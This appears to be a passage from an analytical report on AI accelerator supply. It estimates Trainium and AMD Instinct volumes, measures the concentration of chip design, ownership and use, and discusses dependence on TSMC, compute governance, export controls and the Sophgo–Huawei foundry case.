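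Morgan Stanley came closer in February 2025, when it used TSMC's CoWoS packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis's production estimates imply that 2025 accounted for about four-fifths of all Trainium2 chips made by the end of that year. Combined with Morgan Stanley's forecast, that share gives a total of just under 1.4 million.

Amazon's own count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is not exact either. Amazon described them as "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and the count may date from early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests this could add an error of about 10 percent. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, 1.4 million chips are equivalent to about 930,000 H100s.

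Estimates differ even more for the older chips. One implies that Amazon added about 200,000 first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, and another implies about 1 million. But these chips are about 30 percent as fast as Trainium2, so they add between 40,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### Customers and volumes in 2026

Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, was the only large outside user of Trainium2, according to SemiAnalysis. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Rainier was specific to Anthropic and that he hoped to offer other customers large clusters with Trainium3, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025).

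OpenAI has since become the second big customer. In July Amazon (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI had each committed to several gigawatts of Trainium over multiple years. It also named Uber, Pinterest and some start-ups as customers. Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed by the spring, according to *AWS Trainium Chips Deliver 30-40% Better Performance*, a summary of Jassy's annual letter to shareholders.

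The best clue to volumes in 2026 is Jassy's remark in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, including Nvidia's. Garman said in December that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, or about 1 million a year. If Amazon is already installing them at that rate, the other 1.25 million or so would be mostly Trainium, only a little more than the roughly 1.1 million Trainium2 chips it added in 2025. The computing power Trainium adds each year would still have roughly doubled, because Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast. This estimate is loose because it combines the current pace of installation with a plan for the next two years.

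Amazon's chip revenue does not help much with the count, because it includes Graviton and Nitro and measures what customers pay to rent the chips. It passed an annual rate of $25 billion in July. When the rate was just over $20 billion, Jassy wrote in his letter that it would be about $50 billion if the business sold its chips to AWS and others. He also expected Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it reached full scale.

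Trainium may not remain purely an in-house chip. In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a separate organization that reports to Jassy. Xie and colleagues see this as preparation for selling chips to outside buyers. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Amazon would then compete directly with Nvidia and AMD for customers who run their own data centers.

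### How AMD builds the Instinct chips

AMD is arguably Nvidia's largest competitor in merchant AI chips. Its first big success in this market was the MI300X, released in December 2023. TSMC makes the chip's eight compute dies on a 5 nm process and stacks them on top of four I/O dies from an older 6 nm process. It then uses CoWoS to join the I/O dies to eight stacks of HBM. The package has more than twice as much memory as an H100.

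Building the chip from small dies raises the yield. The I/O dies contain cache and the connections to memory and other chips. These circuits shrink little on newer processes, so AMD loses little by making them on cheaper 6 nm wafers, and it saves scarce 5 nm capacity for the dies that do the arithmetic.

AMD can also change the mix of dies. The MI300A, a version for scientific computing, has CPU dies in place of some of the accelerator dies. The supercomputer El Capitan uses about 44,500 MI300As.

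| Chip | Released | Compute dies | I/O dies | HBM | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | 5 nm | 6 nm | 192 GB | $10,000–15,000 |
| MI325X | October 2024 | 5 nm | 6 nm | 256 GB | $10,000–20,000 |
| MI355X | June 2025 | 3 nm | 6 nm | 288 GB | $25,000–30,000 |
| MI455X | Second half of 2026 | 2 nm | 3 nm | 432 GB | — |

The MI325X was an MI300X with more memory. It sold poorly, partly because it reached customers at about the same time as Nvidia's much faster B200. The MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, did better. AMD began volume production ahead of schedule, and the series quickly brought in most of the company's Instinct revenue.

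AMD has moved its compute dies to 2 nm with the MI455X, part of the MI400 series. The compute dies no longer compete with Google's and Amazon's chips for 3 nm wafers, but the I/O dies now do, and 2 nm capacity is also short. AMD also sells the chip in a complete rack called Helios, which has 72 accelerators and AMD's own server processors.

Deployments of the MI455X and Helios had begun by the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). They were still at an early stage. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) reported that AMD planned to expand Helios production in the fourth quarter and, citing Reuters, that Meta was testing early systems. Most Instinct chips in use in late 2026 are therefore from the MI300 and MI350 series.

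### AMD's sales and the Chinese write-down

AMD reports Instinct sales together with those of its EPYC server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct's share. AMD said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about $7.2 billion for 2025. Its ranges for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion, which implies that the fourth quarter was by far the strongest, at around $2.6 billion.

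At $12,500 each, the middle of the MI300X's price range, $7.2 billion would buy 576,000 chips, or 288,000 at $25,000, a typical price for the MI350 series. AMD sold both in 2025, so the true number is probably between the two, and well below the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon added that year. But an Instinct chip is much faster than a Trainium2. The MI300X has about 1.3 times the peak speed of an H100, and Microsoft reportedly pays around $10,000 per MI300X, or $7,700 per H100-equivalent. That is more than Amazon's $6,000 for Trainium2, but it includes AMD's profit and engineering costs.

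Export controls hurt AMD's sales in the first half of 2025. AMD had designed the MI308X, a weaker version of the MI300X, to comply with US rules on sales to China, but in April 2025 the US government restricted that chip as well. AMD took a charge of about $800 million, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of revenue over the year. After obtaining export licenses, it sold about $390 million of the chips to China in the fourth quarter and reversed about $360 million of the write-down.

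### The agreement with OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct chips over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI400 series in the second half of 2026. In return AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI receives the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

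The warrants work much like a discount that AMD pays in shares. They gave OpenAI a reason to commit to a chip that AMD had not yet finished, and AMD gained a large customer for its first rack system. Since AMD was still increasing Helios production in the fourth quarter of 2026, much of the first gigawatt will probably arrive in 2027.

The arrangement also makes AMD's sales harder to interpret, because accounting rules generally require a company to subtract the value of warrants it gives customers from its revenue. AMD's accounting for the warrants was one of the main topics of its November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Dividing the reduced revenue by the full price of a chip underestimates the number of chips sold.

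### Why AMD's share of CoWoS may overstate its accelerators

Morgan Stanley forecasts that AMD will use a larger share of CoWoS capacity in 2027, and Yang reported that the bank attributes the increase to demand for processors to support AI agents. An agent searches files, runs code and calls other programs, and much of this work takes place on ordinary server processors. If AMD packages more of these processors with CoWoS, its share of the capacity will rise even if it makes no more accelerators, so the forecast doesn't necessarily imply a jump in Instinct sales.

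AMD's data center revenue grew by 97 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $8.5 billion, while its sales of server processors more than doubled, according to Kovar. Instinct revenue must therefore have grown by less than 97 percent. Epoch AI put it at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so it was at most $3.3 billion to $4.7 billion a year later. AMD expects that its server processor revenue could double in 2027. Instinct sales may well grow quickly too as Helios deliveries increase, but the CoWoS forecast alone is not enough to estimate by how much.

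## Who ends up with the computing power

Nvidia's competitors now supply about a third of new AI computing power, which suggests a less concentrated industry. But one company may design a chip, another manufacture it, a cloud company own it and an AI developer rent it. Custom chips have affected each of these groups differently.

### Chip designers

Chips designed by Nvidia provided just over 66 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google's chips provided about 18 percent, and chips from Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei provided the other 16 percent or so.

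AI chip design is almost as concentrated as a market split equally between two companies, according to the Herfindahl index, which economists often use to measure concentration. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Nvidia's 66 percent and Google's 18 percent alone contribute 66² + 18² = 4,680. The other three companies share the remaining 16 percent, which brings the total to about 4,770 if their shares are equal and 4,940 if one of them has nearly all of it.

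Epoch AI's chart of these shares exaggerates how far Nvidia's share has fallen, because it starts with Nvidia at 100 percent in early 2022, a period for which the data omit other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, TPUs from the last quarter of that year, and Amazon's and AMD's chips from 2024. Google was already on its fourth generation of TPUs in 2022.

Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about as concentrated, with an index of about 4,820. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia had 65.5 percent of the quarter's sales. Google had 22 percent, more than its share of the accumulated total, having gained on the smaller designers. Nvidia's share of new computing power was similar in early 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly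 data imply 62 percent, or 68 percent without Trainium2, whose numbers the institute later cut.

The data for 2026 are partial. New computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that growth continued, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, were 22 to 26 percent of the total, depending on whether that means Broadcom's fiscal quarter or the calendar quarter. The same calculation gives only about 15 percent for the previous quarter. Google's share seems to rise and fall with its product cycle, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting shift.

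### Chip owners

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about a quarter of the total.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | TPUs (three-quarters), Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
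| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% | Nvidia, AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |

Ownership is much less concentrated than design, with a Herfindahl index of roughly 1,300, but custom chips have made it more concentrated. The five companies own 71 percent of all computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and around 60 percent of the computing power from Nvidia's chips. Much of the gap between 60 and 71 percent comes from TPUs and Trainium, since Epoch AI assigns all of those chips sold by the end of 2025 to Google or Amazon. Google's Nvidia chips total only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, not far above Oracle's total. Without TPUs, Google would no doubt have bought more Nvidia chips, but it would have had to outbid Microsoft and Meta for them.

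Nvidia's chips have spread more widely because anyone can order them. About 40 percent of their computing power went to buyers outside the five, including dozens of smaller cloud companies (neoclouds) and national projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, partly to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating the market, according to Epoch AI.

AMD also sells its chips to other companies, but has fewer large customers. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft bought about 80 percent of all MI300X chips in 2024, and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI treats those shares as high-end estimates.

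### AI developers

Chip ownership doesn't show who uses the computing power or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising and recommendations, and Google also supplies cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

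| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

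The shares in the last column assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time. About 20 million had been sold, but chips take weeks or months to install. If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had around half of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers probably had less than half.

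That may not last. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world total, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five.

Custom chips have helped make this group larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025 (range 35 to 70 percent). TPUs and Nvidia chips made up the rest. If Amazon and Google had not designed their own chips, Anthropic would have had to compete with OpenAI for Nvidia's, probably at higher prices.

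### Do TPU sales spread computing power?

Anthropic's experience supports the main argument for custom chips, that more chip designers give developers more suppliers and weaken Nvidia's control over prices and delivery dates. The argument against is that only very large companies can afford to design a chip or reserve enough of TSMC's capacity to make it. Everyone else has to rent from those companies, which can turn customers away or keep the chips for themselves. Google's recent sales of TPUs to outsiders are a good test of this argument because they give other companies control of some of the chips.

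The largest sale is to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt of Ironwoods planned for 2026 is about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would provide as much computing power as 1.4 million H100s, more than Anthropic's entire supply at the end of 2025. Google will not own these chips, so the sale makes ownership more dispersed, although ownership of the data center is complicated.

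Other buyers have followed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, TPUs now run in Meta's own data centers. Oracle's cloud will offer them in 2027. In *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Google has also been courting cloud providers that Nvidia backs.

Most of the known buyers already had a lot of computing power. Meta and Oracle are among the five largest owners, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest users. A sale from Google to Meta lowers Google's share but doesn't change the top five's combined share. The most promising exception is Crux AI, a new cloud company led by a former Google executive. It plans to build data centers and offer TPUs to anyone who wants them, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем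 желающим* (2026). If it succeeds, smaller developers will have a source of TPUs outside Google's cloud.

According to Ghoshal (2026), *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, Google still decides how many TPUs to sell, and in July it was keeping most of them. It has reason to limit sales, because each TPU it sells may mean it has to buy another Nvidia chip. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says Google has to install large numbers of Nvidia chips because it doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centers.

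Renting can also spread computing power without changing who owns it. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, even though the two companies compete. But Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for that center and part of a second one, so mainly developers with a lot of money can afford such deals.

On this evidence, custom chips have given a few large developers a real alternative to Nvidia. They have helped smaller developers much less. Those developers are still more likely to get an Nvidia chip from a neocloud than a TPU or Trainium chip from a company other than its designer.

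### The same factories in Taiwan

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia as well as for TPUs, Trainium, Instinct and Jalapeño, so a company that switches from Nvidia to one of the others still depends on TSMC. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC made the chips that provided about 97 percent of the computing power sold, and Huawei's separate supply chain made the rest. That gives a Herfindahl index of about 9,400 across foundries, close to the 10,000 of a complete monopoly.

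Switching chip designers also does little to diversify the rest of the supply chain. The same three companies make nearly all the HBM, and TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A developer that buys from both Nvidia and Google has some protection if one raises prices or delays a product, but almost none if an earthquake or blockade stops production in Taiwan, because it would lose both supplies at once.

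TSMC's factories in Arizona will reduce this risk slowly. The first makes chips on 4 nm, part of the 5 nm family. That process suits Nvidia's Blackwell but is a generation too old for Ironwood, Trainium3 or Jalapeño, which need 3 nm. TSMC can't make those chips in Arizona until its second factory is ready, which is due in the third quarter of 2027. AMD's MI455X needs 2 nm for its compute dies, which will take longer still.

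Packaging is a further obstacle. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, TSMC had no CoWoS line there, so the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build two packaging plants in Arizona. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. This makes Google's reported order more interesting than its size suggests, because a TPU with dies from Arizona and packaging from Intel could be made without going through Taiwan, though its memory would probably still come from South Korea. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan.

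### Why concentration helps governments

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the narrow supply chain, though a weakness for buyers, gives governments a way to regulate AI. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them and keep them from particular buyers, which it cannot easily do with data or algorithms. Few companies can make these chips, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful.

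According to the paper, governments could use this leverage to track who has large amounts of computing power, direct it toward or away from certain uses, and enforce rules, for example by restricting access for developers who break them. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power further, and recommends exempting small-scale computing.

Custom chips are harder to track. Nvidia's sales appear in its accounts, but no sale is recorded when Amazon installs its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Trainium. A registry that relied on sales between companies would also miss these chips, so it would need reports from the foundry or the owner. Customs records help with national totals because most chips have to leave Taiwan, whoever designed them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses such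 records to estimate that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there.

Chips from companies other than Nvidia also complicate rules about the hardware itself. If a government had wanted every AI chip to report its location in 2025, Nvidia's cooperation would have covered about two-thirds of computing power, and Google's about half of the rest. Amazon, AMD and now OpenAI would also have to build in the feature. This is manageable while all these companies are American, and a chip that never leaves Google's own buildings is difficult to smuggle. The need for such a feature will grow as Google and Amazon sell chips to outsiders.

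Export controls have so far been hardest to enforce on merchant chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Most of the chips appear to have passed through server makers or small cloud companies in Asia. Smugglers have fewer such routes for custom chips, but customers can use those chips remotely. As of early 2026, US rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, so for TPUs and Trainium, the cloud owner's checks on its customers matter more than customs inspections.

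The foundry remains a checkpoint for nearly every design. But TSMC has to know whose chip it is making.

### Sophgo, Huawei and the foundry rule

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

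Heim estimated that TSMC had made almost 3 million dies of this design, Reuters reported in April 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents, provided Huawei could find the memory and package all the dies successfully. So a single customer that TSMC had failed to check may have supplied China with more computing power than the median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips.

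In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and issued new due-diligence rules for foundries. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI accelerator. It can drop that presumption if the designer has US approval or authorization, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit applies to the finished chip because a customer could otherwise order small, harmless-looking dies and have someone else join them into an accelerator.

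The original list of approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the rule puts little burden on the chips discussed here and mainly affects newcomers. Other designers based in Taiwan and countries friendly to the United States had automatic authorization until April 13, 2026. After that date, the rule's text requires them to apply. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw a broader rule on worldwide chip exports, but it left the foundry rule in place.

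The rule closes the route that Sophgo used, but it came too late for the dies already delivered. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had also found TSMC-made dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. TSMC faced a US investigation that could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to the Reuters report of April 2025. A fine of that size would give TSMC a strong reason to examine unfamiliar customers closely. These would most often be small companies ordering their first custom chip, so the checks could make it harder for new designers to enter a market that already has few.
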